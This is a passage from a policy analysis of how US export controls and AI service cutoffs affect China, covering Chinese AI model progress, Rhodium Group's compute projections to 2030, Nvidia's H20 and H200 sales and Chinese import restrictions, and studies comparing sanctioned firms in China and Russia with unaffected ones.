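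Chinese AI companies also had a protected home market. The Chinese government kept ChatGPT out, so hardly any ordinary Chinese users were choosing between it and Ernie. Without OpenAI's cutoff, some start-ups would have kept using its models unofficially, but Chinese companies would still have had most of the home market to themselves. Anthropic's exclusion came later still, and the big companies it affected were already developing their own models.

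The effect of the chip controls is harder to judge, because they could have both hindered and helped Chinese developers. A shortage of chips slows training, but it also rewards developers who make models that are cheap to run, which attract customers abroad. Jin and colleagues found that after the controls of October 2022, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards methods that need less computing.

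The study also looked for an effect on the use of open software by counting how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied AI projects in the weeks around four American policy decisions from 2022 to 2024 (three chip controls and one subsidy law). On average, every 100 projects gained 14.3 extra copies a week from Chinese developers and 1.2 from American ones.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. The study identifies a developer's country only by the time of day, counting everything up to hour 17 as Chinese and everything later as American. If the times are in Universal Time, as GitHub's records normally are, the "Chinese" hours include the European working day and the morning in New York. DeepSeek also released an important model, V3, on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of the last policy decision, and some of the copying may have been a response to V3. None of the four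 decisions cut off access to a model, so the study doesn't measure the effect of OpenAI's block.

Openness also had other causes. The Chinese government was encouraging open and collaborative innovation in 2015, years before the chip controls, and any newcomer with better-known rivals has a commercial reason to give its product away. The cutoffs may have strengthened the case for software that foreign suppliers cannot withdraw. But most of the growth in Chinese models would probably have happened without OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions, so this is one of the weakest cases of acceleration so far.

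### How far behind Chinese models are

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), written for the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with a group of G7 countries and their partners. It rates the two sides as equal in AI models and the G7 group as dominant in chips and cloud computing.

Chinese models can match American ones in a broad rating and still lag at the top. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated in internal discussions that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones, and thought the gap could grow to nine months if American companies completely stopped distillation. The estimate reached the public second-hand, through The Information and then Parekh, but DeepSeek's staff know better than most what their models depend on, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate their weakness in private.

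If the estimate is right, access to American models' answers saves Chinese developers three to six months. Even Chinese-owned models that anyone can download learned partly from American models, and many were trained on Nvidia chips. Existing models will keep working without both foreign inputs, but their successors will take longer to develop.

Chinese developers kept the gap in models this small with far less computing power than their American rivals, and some of the computing power they used was smuggled or rented. The US government is trying to cut off the rented part with the November rule. Models already in training or on sale will show little of the effect, so comparisons made in late 2026 can't yet measure it.

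### Rhodium Group's projections to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares all the AI computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. It projects both totals under two American policies.

Under the "transactional" policy, Chinese companies may rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the US government stops smuggling and unlicensed remote access and withdraws the licences it has granted for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Each policy has two outcomes for 2030, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows:

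| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | US lead in 2030, fast Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

With strict enforcement, the United States would have 12 times as much computing as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of 6 times as much. The effect would come quickly because Chinese firms would lose access to rented chips as soon as their contracts ended, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

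Chinese chip production matters more by 2030. If it grows slowly, Chinese firms would have only about 6 units for every 100, less than in 2027, because American computing would grow faster than theirs. If it grows fast, they would have 20, and domestic chips would more than make up the share lost in 2027. That is still fewer than the 33 units they would have under the transactional policy with the same factories.

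That last comparison assumes that American policy doesn't affect how fast Chinese production grows, which is what the two sides of the debate disagree about. Suppose strict enforcement turns slow growth into fast growth, because Chinese AI companies that can't rent Nvidia chips buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead. The choice is then between transactional policy with slow growth and strict enforcement with fast growth, and the American lead in 2030 is 5 times in both cases. Strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead for a few years and left China with a much larger chip industry.

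If Chinese chip production would grow at the same rate whether or not enforcement is strict, strict enforcement keeps the American lead larger throughout. Epoch AI's estimates of the high-bandwidth memory shortage suggest slow growth is more likely than fast growth, at least until 2028. Huawei already can't meet demand for its Ascend chips, and more orders don't increase the supply of memory.

These figures are projections made two weeks after the remote-access rule took effect, and they rest on assumptions about policy and factories. The US government may also lack the means for strict enforcement. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a policy overview, notes that enforcers can't track AI chips at scale and that buyers can work through subsidiaries and intermediaries. Rhodium Group itself thinks a muddled course between the two policies is most likely. The past two years have also shown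 that a lead in computing is not the same as a lead in models.

The value of a lead of a few years depends on what AI can do in that time. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think models may soon be able to build their successors without human help, which could turn a temporary advantage in computing into a lasting one. They also argue that American developers can slow down for safety only if Chinese developers do too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees such self-improvement as one more step in normal development and would rather keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

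## What China did when American chips were offered again

The US government has twice allowed sales to China of Nvidia chips it had earlier banned, which provides a partial test of Huang's view that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent. Both times, Chinese officials obstructed the sales. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter when the US government stopped their sale, but only about $60 million after sales became legal again. The more powerful H200 sold better, but Chinese officials let in far fewer than companies wanted.

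### The H20, from halt to refusal

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within US limits set in 2023. It does only about 15 percent as many calculations a second as an H100, but it has fast memory and runs the Nvidia software that most AI developers already use.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April, but it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply contracts it no longer needed (Nvidia, 2025). Some buyers were probably stockpiling, so the sales may overstate normal demand.

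In the following quarter Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China, but sold about $650 million worth elsewhere (Nvidia, 2025). Accounts of when sales resumed differ because permission came in stages. According to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), US officials began reviewing applications in late July and granted some licences over the next few weeks, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by 27 August. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to 25 January 2026, puts total revenue under those licences at about $60 million. That is little more than 1 percent of its H20 sales in the quarter of the halt.

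Chinese officials had discouraged purchases of the H20 even before the American halt. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators were guiding companies away from it, and the Financial Times reported in March 2025 that energy-efficiency rules from China's planning agency would discourage its use. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls by US lawmakers for exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large internet companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another reduced chip made for China.

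Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November 2025 that sizable orders had "never materialized", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that the company described its data centre chip sales there as essentially nil.

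Refusing the H20 was a gesture that required fairly little sacrifice from China. Huawei's 910C could do calculations several times as fast as the H20, although Huawei couldn't make enough of them and its software was less familiar.

### The H200 and a second set of approvals

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same computing power as an H100, more than six times that of the H20, and more memory. The US government began judging export applications case by case in January 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and granted Nvidia its first licence in February.

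The American licences covered only small amounts for named customers. Every chip had to pass through the United States for inspection and incurred a 25 percent tariff there. Nvidia could not pass the tariff on to its customers (Nvidia, 2026), so the tariff doesn't explain why they bought so little. By May, ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy the chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

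Chinese buyers also needed their own government's permission. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, decides on each purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which relays Financial Times reporting. In its accounts for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia wrote that the Chinese government had restricted sales and that the company had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed. Nvidia had already taken a $0.4 billion charge for unwanted H200 stock and supply contracts.

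That filing is the best evidence of the Chinese restrictions, because Nvidia could face legal action for misleading investors. Most of the detail comes from unnamed people. The planning agency and the industry ministry did not answer Reuters' questions for *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which AsiaOne published.

Chinese officials relaxed their position a little in the summer. According to a July report by The Information, cited by AsiaOne, they told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for running finished models. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s.

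Officials wanted each company to keep most of its American allowance of up to 100,000 chips off the mainland, and they steered buyers towards Hong Kong. The city doesn't have enough electricity to run them all. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 600,000 H200s would draw around 900 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station.

Even Nvidia assumed in its August forecast that it would earn no revenue from data centre processors in China (Nvidia, 2026), but it then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping them.

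| Period | American rules | Nvidia's sales of these chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | H20 allowed until 9 April | $4.6 billion |
| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | H20 needs a licence, none granted until the summer | None |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Some H20 licences | About $60 million |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | H200 licences for named customers | Under $0.9 billion |
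| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | H200 licences for named customers | $2.4 billion |
| After 17 November 2026 | Licensing policy still in place | No shipments planned |

Nvidia did not say how many chips the $2.4 billion paid for. At a plausible price of $30,000 each, it would have bought about 80,000. That fits reports that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000.

Two people told Reuters that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. That number is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales to China. At the same price of $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than five times those sales over the previous two quarters. Either Nvidia still owned most of the chips or the number is too high.

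Kress did not explain the November halt or say whether it was permanent. Huang had resigned days earlier at the board's request, after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore computing company under investigation. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) found the new management clearly more cautious about China. The board's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Chinese import limits may have contributed to the halt, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. Unlike the limits of the previous months, the halt is therefore not good evidence that China refused the chips.

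### What the companies wanted

Prices are the clearest evidence of demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s (roughly $110,000 a chip), about three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters source. Buyers would be unlikely to have paid so much for a processor two generations old if Huawei's products had been an equal substitute. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules still bar from China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

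The higher price partly reflects how few H200s were available. Demand for computing was also rising everywhere, and Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet it. A company might therefore have bought an H200 on the unofficial market because it couldn't get a Huawei chip. But Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips abroad on a large scale, and when officials allowed some imports, they approved them for training, where developers have had the most trouble with Huawei's chips.

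The largest reported order was for a weaker product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, which US rules allow Nvidia to sell in China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Huawei's expected 2026 output of 1.5 million AI chips would cost $30 billion at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for one of the better models. The Nvidia cards may not be delivered, though, because Chinese officials had reportedly stopped purchases of a similar card a year before.

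H20 orders are weaker evidence of what companies wanted, because official pressure and weak demand may both have kept orders down. Kress mentioned competition as well as politics, and an internet company that could get enough 910Cs had some reason to prefer them.

Chinese companies gave up a lot of computing power because of the limits on the H200. The 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Chinese officials chose to do without most of the 600,000, at least for a time, during a worldwide shortage.

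### Why Chinese officials refused

Fear of another cutoff is an obvious motive. In less than two years, American officials stopped H20 sales, allowed them again, opened H200 sales, and then, in November 2026, restricted renting chips abroad. Any company that had planned around steady H200 deliveries would have been in trouble when Nvidia stopped shipping.

But an H200 keeps working after a cutoff, so fear of a cutoff is also a reason to buy as many as possible while sales last. Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory before earlier controls, and their government didn't stop them. This fear explains why officials want Huawei's chips in widespread use, but not why they would leave hundreds of thousands of finished American processors in a warehouse. Their reason for that would have to be fear of a slower kind of dependence, in which engineers keep writing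 software for Nvidia's chips and companies put off moving to Chinese ones.

A desire to protect domestic chipmakers fits the pattern better. Officials reportedly allowed the H200 for training models, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserved the work of running finished models for Chinese suppliers. The planning agency that approves each import has also backed Huawei in disputes over state support. Steering American chips to Hong Kong would keep them out of mainland data centres, where they would compete with Huawei's.

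Huawei hardly needs protection from lost sales in 2026, because it already can't get enough memory to meet demand. Protection makes more sense as a plan for later years, when Huawei and its smaller Chinese rivals expect to make many more chips and will need customers whose software already runs on those chips.

In July 2025, the regulator said it was concerned about security. The concern had some basis, since American politicians were discussing location tracking for exported chips, and Chinese companies can't easily inspect a foreign processor's circuits. But the H20 and H200 belong to the same Nvidia family, so a serious fear of hidden controls should have applied to both. Officials still let ByteDance and Tencent install about 10,000 H200s each. Security may explain why officials wanted American chips kept out of government systems, but it doesn't explain why their policy treated training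 models differently from running them.

The refusals could also have been a way to bargain for better chips. Within months of China rejecting the H20, Trump offered a chip more than six times as powerful. If Chinese officials were bargaining, this would have encouraged them to hold out again, this time for Blackwell. But Trump's decision also followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, so the refusal may not have caused it. After the second refusal, the US government didn't offer a better chip. It instead tightened its rules on rented computing, just before Trump travelled to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

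Officials' actions are mostly explained by a desire to protect domestic chipmakers so that China could later do without American chips. They probably wanted that independence so much because they feared the United States would withdraw its chips. Bargaining may have influenced the timing, particularly in 2025. The security argument is the hardest to reconcile with the imports they allowed.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

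Huang argued that American companies should supply as much of the Chinese market as they can. In April 2026 he called conceding it "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is that developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs with Nvidia's software, that moving those programs to another chip takes time and money, and that every year of sales adds to both. On this reasoning, the sales also deprive Chinese chipmakers of orders and fault reports that would help them improve, and earn Nvidia money that it can spend on research.

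Nvidia's H20 chip is the best evidence for the argument that US restrictions pushed China away from American chips. Chinese officials were already discouraging purchases, but companies still bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s every few months until April 2025. Large orders stopped only after the US government had halted sales and Chinese officials had increased their pressure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The US halt may have helped turn Chinese officials' discouragement into firmer restrictions.

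Huawei was also making more AI chips in those months, which gave officials an alternative to promote, and the United States and China were fighting over tariffs. Official resistance had begun before the halt and might have hardened without it, so the timing gives only limited support to Huang's warning that cutoffs push China towards self-reliance.

His remedy worked less well. When the US allowed chip sales again, Chinese companies did not go back to depending on American chips, because they were no longer free to buy the ones they preferred. Those sales can slow Chinese chipmakers only if Chinese officials let American chips compete, and the officials reserved the largest future market, running models for users, for domestic suppliers.

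The argument about research money has also weakened. Nvidia's total revenue rose from $44.1 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Nvidia. China's $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of the later quarter's revenue.

Anthropic and others who favour denying China American chips argue that China will build its own whether or not it can buy them, so sales only give it more computing power. According to Rhodium Group, these advocates believe that any delay in tightening controls could let China take the lead from the United States.

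In 2026, Chinese officials kept promoting domestic chips while better American ones were on offer, which supports the claim that substitution would continue regardless. Their reported plan was to train models on H200s and run them on Chinese processors. Supporters of denying chips to China warn about this outcome, since China would get American computing power without slowing its own industry. As long as memory supply limits Huawei's output, an imported H200 adds to the computing power in China and takes almost no sales from Huawei.

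China bought too few chips to matter much to the American lead. If Nvidia sold about 80,000 H200s in the quarter to October, those chips provided less than half a percent of the computing power of all the chips it is expected to ship in 2026. Even 600,000 would provide under 3 percent. Advocates of denying China the chips could answer that sales stayed low only because Chinese officials refused the offer, and that American policy shouldn't depend on such refusals. They could also point out that one good developer can train a strong model with a few tens of thousands of chips.

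Rhodium Group thinks all three sides are giving something up and playing down the loss. China gives up computing power, supporters of controls give up Chinese revenue, and supporters of sales give up tighter controls in the hope that dependence will bring influence later. In 2026 the supporters of sales got the least in return, with little revenue and no visible influence.

Huang's supporters can fairly reply that nobody has tried the policy he wanted. The American offer covered an ageing chip, in limited numbers, under licences that officials could stop granting. A company deciding which software to write for the next five years had little reason to rely on it. When the US government fully restored sales of chip-design software in July 2025, Chinese customers soon bought more than before. Chinese vendors had no complete replacement for the software used to design advanced chips, and the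 restored access came without a quota. Huawei's AI chips, by contrast, were good enough for Chinese officials to risk doing without most of the H200s, though Chinese companies would have preferred to have them.

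## Studies that compare affected firms with unaffected ones

Nobody can observe how Huawei would have done without US government restrictions. Its sales and research budget since 2019 also reflect state support, a pandemic and a worldwide memory shortage, and one company's history isn't enough to separate these causes. Economists can better estimate a cutoff's effect by comparing many affected firms with similar unaffected ones. In China, most such studies find that affected firms put more into research, but their results on patents differ. In both China and Russia, firms hit by the broadest cutoffs lost a large share of their sales.

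### How the comparison works

Economists usually make this comparison with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that the firms affected by a cutoff filed an average of 10 patents a year before it and 16 after it, an increase of 6. Over the same years, similar firms that lost no services went from 8 patents to 12, an increase of 4. The affected firms would probably have filed about 4 more patents a year even without the cutoff, so its estimated effect is 6 minus 4, or 2 patents a year.

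The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the cutoff, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without it, so they check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. Even if they did, something else may have pushed them apart at the time of the cutoff, such as a new subsidy for one group.

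The comparison is also misleading if the cutoff affects the "unaffected" firms. If a blacklisted company's customers move to a rival, the gap between the two exaggerates the damage to the industry. The rival may also start replacing American technology because it fears being blacklisted next, as the memory maker YMTC did in 2019, and then the gap understates how much the cutoff encouraged self-reliance. The method therefore shows how some firms did relative to others, which can differ a lot from how the country did.

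### China's response to the 2007 controls

The best evidence that export controls can increase innovation comes from a 2007 US rule on exports to China. The draft, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in July 2006, covered 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses, including jet engines, lathes and optical fibres. After public comments and a review, BIS dropped 18 categories, including some textile machinery and measuring instruments. From June 2007, American exporters needed a licence for the other 59 if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. Many exporters couldn't tell which Chinese firms had military ties and avoided doubtful sales.

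*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese manufacturers that had imported controlled goods before 2007 with manufacturers that had imported dropped goods but no controlled ones. The study follows about 10,000 firms from 2000 to 2013 and adjusts for differences between counties and for each firm's earlier growth and patenting. It also makes a similar comparison between Chinese suppliers of the two kinds of goods.

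| Outcome | Change relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the US | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Inventors named on applications | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |
| Domestic suppliers' applications related to controlled goods | +361% |

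The two groups had shown similar trends in research and patenting before 2007, and affected firms were still more likely to patent six years later. Many of their new patents were unrelated to the goods they had lost, which suggests that the firms changed their products or methods as well as looking for replacements. The number of patents that the Chinese patent office later granted also increased. The office rejects applications that duplicate known foreign technology, so copying is unlikely to explain the result. Domestic suppliers filed more patents related to the controlled goods, but their other patents and their research spending did not clearly rise.

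Some of these percentage increases start from a very small base. Suppliers' 361 percent increase was from about 2 related applications a year per 100 firms to about 9. Across all 1,321 suppliers of controlled goods, that is about 90 more applications a year. Among the importing firms, total applications rose from about 24 to 34 per 100 firms. These counts are approximate because the study's formula gives less weight to firms with very many patents.

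The import figures probably overstate the loss because every affected firm had, by definition, imported a controlled product before 2007, and no comparison firm had. A factory that bought an American lathe in 2004 might not have needed another in 2008 anyway, while a comparison firm's imports of controlled goods could only rise from zero. This may also explain why affected firms apparently didn't buy more from Germany or Japan, although the rule didn't apply to manufacturers there. When Liu and colleagues compared imports product by product, purchases of controlled goods still fell, but the estimates were much less certain.

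The supplier result relies on tax records that show which firms sold to which. These records begin only in 2014, so the study assumes that the same firms were suppliers before 2007. The records would include a Chinese company that developed a substitute after 2007 and won customers with it, but they might omit one that tried and failed.

Other ways of choosing the comparison firms give weaker results. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, patents still rose, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. A third method, with a smaller sample, showed higher research spending but no clear rise in total patents. The increase in patents related to controlled goods was the most consistent result across the methods.

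The response was concentrated in firms not owned by the state. However, state-owned firms made up less than 2 percent of the observations, too few to show whether they responded differently.

### How far the 2007 result applies to later cutoffs

The final rule also covered 14 kinds of software and technology, but Liu and colleagues studied only physical goods. Unlike a firm that loses access to a cloud service or an AI model, a firm that can't buy another lathe can keep using its old ones while it spends years developing a replacement.

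The 2007 rule was also much narrower than today's controls, since it applied only to military uses of a limited list of goods, software and technology. A Chinese factory that lost access to one American machine could still buy most others and most American software, keep working with American researchers, and use all of these to develop a substitute. A company on the Entity List today may lose all of these at once, and the foreign direct product rule can stop manufacturers in other countries from supplying replacements.

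BIS chose which goods to drop by considering military usefulness first, then how much the US exported and whether other countries sold the same goods. China's 2006 plan for "indigenous innovation" also favoured strategic technologies, so the importers of controlled goods may have received more state support at about the same time. The response among private firms counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

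The study also measures patents rather than working products. A patent on a lathe doesn't show that its owner can build one as accurate as the American model or sell it at a similar price. The affected firms' slightly lower sales and capital suggest that their new ideas had not fully made up for what they had lost.

### Chinese firms on the Entity List

The US government's Entity List names individual companies, so researchers can compare them with similar companies that aren't on it. Researchers who have done this have reached conflicting conclusions.

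*Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that listing reduced innovation. The study matched Chinese firms added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9 percent relative to those of the matched firms, or by 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality, measured by how often later patents cited them.

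The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners did not file fewer patents, and by some measures they filed more. Firms that already had large patent collections were hurt less. After listing, companies worked with fewer American and European inventors and with more from advanced Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea. A listing restricts goods, software and technology, but losing contact with people seems to have done most of the damage to innovation.

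Cao and colleagues also found that unlisted Chinese firms in the same technical fields filed slightly fewer patents, as did firms in fields that build on the restricted technology (phone design, for example, builds on chips). But patenting rose in the fields that the restricted technology draws on, which for chips would include materials and optics. This fits the 2007 result for domestic suppliers. In both cases, a cutoff seems to have created work for Chinese firms that could provide what the affected companies needed.

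Financial accounts show much larger losses than patents do. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examined companies' accounts from 2012 to 2024. The study was done for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Listing reduced revenue by an average of 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent after five. Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on profit or solvency (the ability to pay debts), and concluded that listing makes firms smaller but doesn't usually put them out of business.

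That conclusion about survival is weak because the study includes only firms that were still reporting accounts at least three years after listing. Of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list, only 149 had enough data. The study also measures profit on a logarithmic scale, which normally can't include loss-making firms.

The fall in revenue may overstate the damage to Chinese industry. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see whether listed firms set up new companies to get around the restrictions. A transfer such as Huawei's sale of its Honor phone brand would also look like a pure loss in a study like this. The firms in the sample were also small, with average revenue before listing of about 700 million yuan, less than a thousandth of Huawei's, and few could have expected state support like Huawei's.

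Studies of companies traded on China's stock exchanges give more support to the view that cutoffs backfire. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that being put on the Entity List increased both research spending and patent applications between 2017 and 2022, especially in firms that faced strong competition and high costs. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also found that listing stimulated innovation. Albertson and colleagues mention three more studies with similar results, and one by Huang and colleagues (2025) that links export controls to financial distress and unstable cash flow. A firm may therefore innovate more while its finances get worse.

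Another study of publicly traded manufacturers, *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that listing raised research intensity by 16.58 percent the following year. It attributes the rise partly to government subsidies. The effect was stronger in state-owned companies, the opposite of the 2007 result.

Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, so it can rise simply because sales have fallen, as with Huawei. If a firm's sales fall by 35 percent, the average first-year loss in the MITRE study, its intensity would rise by 16.58 percent even if it cut research spending by about 24 percent. The two studies cover different firms, so this doesn't show that spending fell. Zhang and colleagues' finding that research spending itself rose is better evidence of greater effort.

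The studies may disagree about patents because they count different firms and different kinds of patents. Publicly traded companies can raise money more easily than most, so they may be better able to respond to a cutoff. Companies that want subsidies also have a reason to file many minor patents, which would raise a simple count but not one adjusted for quality. Cao and colleagues' finding about American partners suggests another explanation, since a sample with few firms that have such partners could show a gain where theirs shows a loss.

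None of these studies separates the October 2022 controls on whole classes of chips and equipment from the listing of individual firms. They also don't distinguish the loss of software from the loss of hardware.

### Russian firms under export bans and targeted sanctions

Western export bans after February 2022 covered goods that had made up 36 percent of Russia's imports by value. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) used Russian customs records to follow these goods until the end of 2023. Because countries had banned different products at different times, the study could compare banned and permitted trade within the same narrow categories.

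Russia's imports of banned goods from the countries that banned them fell by 55 percent relative to other trade. Its imports of the same goods from countries such as China and Turkey rose by almost 150 percent. Nearly all of that increase was in goods made elsewhere, and about two-thirds of it originated in the countries that had imposed the bans. Counting all routes, imports of the banned goods fell by 27 percent, so rerouting made up for about half of the loss.

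Egorov and colleagues then compared Russian firms that had imported these goods before the war with firms in the same industry that had not. Revenue at the affected firms fell by about 14 percent and did not recover in 2023. At science and technology companies it fell by 17.6 percent. The value of government contracts that affected firms won fell by 31 percent, so the state doesn't seem to have compensated them with orders. Firms whose suppliers had relied on banned goods lost sales too, even if they had not imported any themselves.

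Competitors did not make up the difference. Industries that had relied more on the banned goods also produced less, and there was no surge of new firms to replace the lost output. The affected firms received 16 percent less rail freight from within Russia. If they had been replacing foreign materials with Russian ones, they would have received more. Rail carries mostly heavy goods, however, so the drop is weak evidence about electronics and no evidence about software.

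The bans were less effective against the most sensitive items. Imports of components that Ukrainian military intelligence considers critical for Russian weapons did not fall significantly. The Russian government seems to have protected its access to a short list of parts while ordinary manufacturers went without.

The 14 percent loss may include some effects of the software cutoffs. A factory that imported German machines was probably more likely to use SAP or to store its data with an American cloud company. Egorov and colleagues controlled for each firm's industry, foreign trade and direct sanctions, but not for the software it used. They also did not study innovation, and two years would have been a short time to see its results.

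Targeted sanctions, which name particular firms, had almost the opposite effect on Russian companies after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. Nigmatulina (2021), in *Misallocation and State Ownership*, estimated that sanctioned firms gained 16.3 percent more capital relative to other firms, and that state-owned ones gained 37 percent. Later versions of the research give larger gains. Nigmatulina (2022), in *Sanctions and misallocation. How sanctioned firms won and Russia lost*, estimated gains of 35 percent for capital and 21 percent for revenue, and another version, which covers more than 900,000 firms, puts the capital gain at 38 percent. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but it appears in every version.

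The Russian government produced that gain by protecting the sanctioned firms with subsidies, contracts and loans. This moved money from more productive private companies to politically connected ones. Nigmatulina estimated in 2021 that this shift lowered Russian productivity by at least 0.33 percent, and by up to 3 percent in the most affected sectors.

The supposedly unaffected firms also suffered. Keerati, in *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*, found that companies cut off from foreign lenders shrank less than their unsanctioned peers. In a difference-in-differences study, that looks like a benefit of sanctions even though the sanctioned companies got smaller. The Chinese studies could mislead in the same way. If Beijing gives blacklisted companies money that other firms would have used better, the blacklisted companies will appear to have gained from the cutoff.

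### Where the ideas behind Chinese patents come from

In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (June 2026), Chen and Esposito reported that Chinese inventions rely less and less on American science. They translated the titles and summaries of 6.7 million Chinese patents and searched earlier scientific papers for the same technical phrases. A patent that mentions a "layered oxide structure", for example, would match papers about that battery material. In 2000, Chinese papers accounted for 1 percent of the matches and American papers for 32 percent. The Chinese share overtook the American share in 2021, and by 2025 China had 26 percent and the United States 17 percent.

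China also produced more of the newest ideas. Among phrases less than ten years old, the share that first appeared in a Chinese paper rose from 7 to 46 percent, while the American share fell from 21 to 12 percent. Older ideas still came mostly from abroad, with 41 percent first appearing in American papers and 3 percent in Chinese ones.

The study does not establish that the cutoffs caused the lines to cross two years after Huawei's listing. The Chinese share had been rising since long before 2019, and the study has no comparison group to show how it would have developed without the cutoffs. Chinese scientists also publish far more papers now than they did in 2000, so almost any technical phrase is more likely to appear in one of those papers, regardless of what the inventor read.

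The pattern across fields doesn't suggest a large effect of cutoffs either. In the technologies that the US government treats as strategic, where one would expect the controls to matter most, the Chinese share of patents rose from 2 to 24 percent, slightly less than it did across all patents. A proper test would compare restricted fields with similar unrestricted ones and look for a change at the time of each restriction.

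Cao and colleagues found that listing hurt firms less in sectors where Chinese innovation relied more on domestic knowledge. If that reliance keeps growing, cutting off scientific contact will probably do less damage than it did before 2020. But a country can publish the leading research on chips and still be unable to build the machines that make them.

### Effort, output and capability

The studies measured different things after cutoffs of very different breadth:

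| Study | Cutoff | Effort | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 categories of goods for military use, China, 2007 | Research spending +49% | Patents +41%, sales −3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, China, 2013–2019 | Not measured | Patents −10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List, China, 2017–2022 | Research spending up | Patents up |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List, China, 2012–2024 | Not measured | Revenue −58% |
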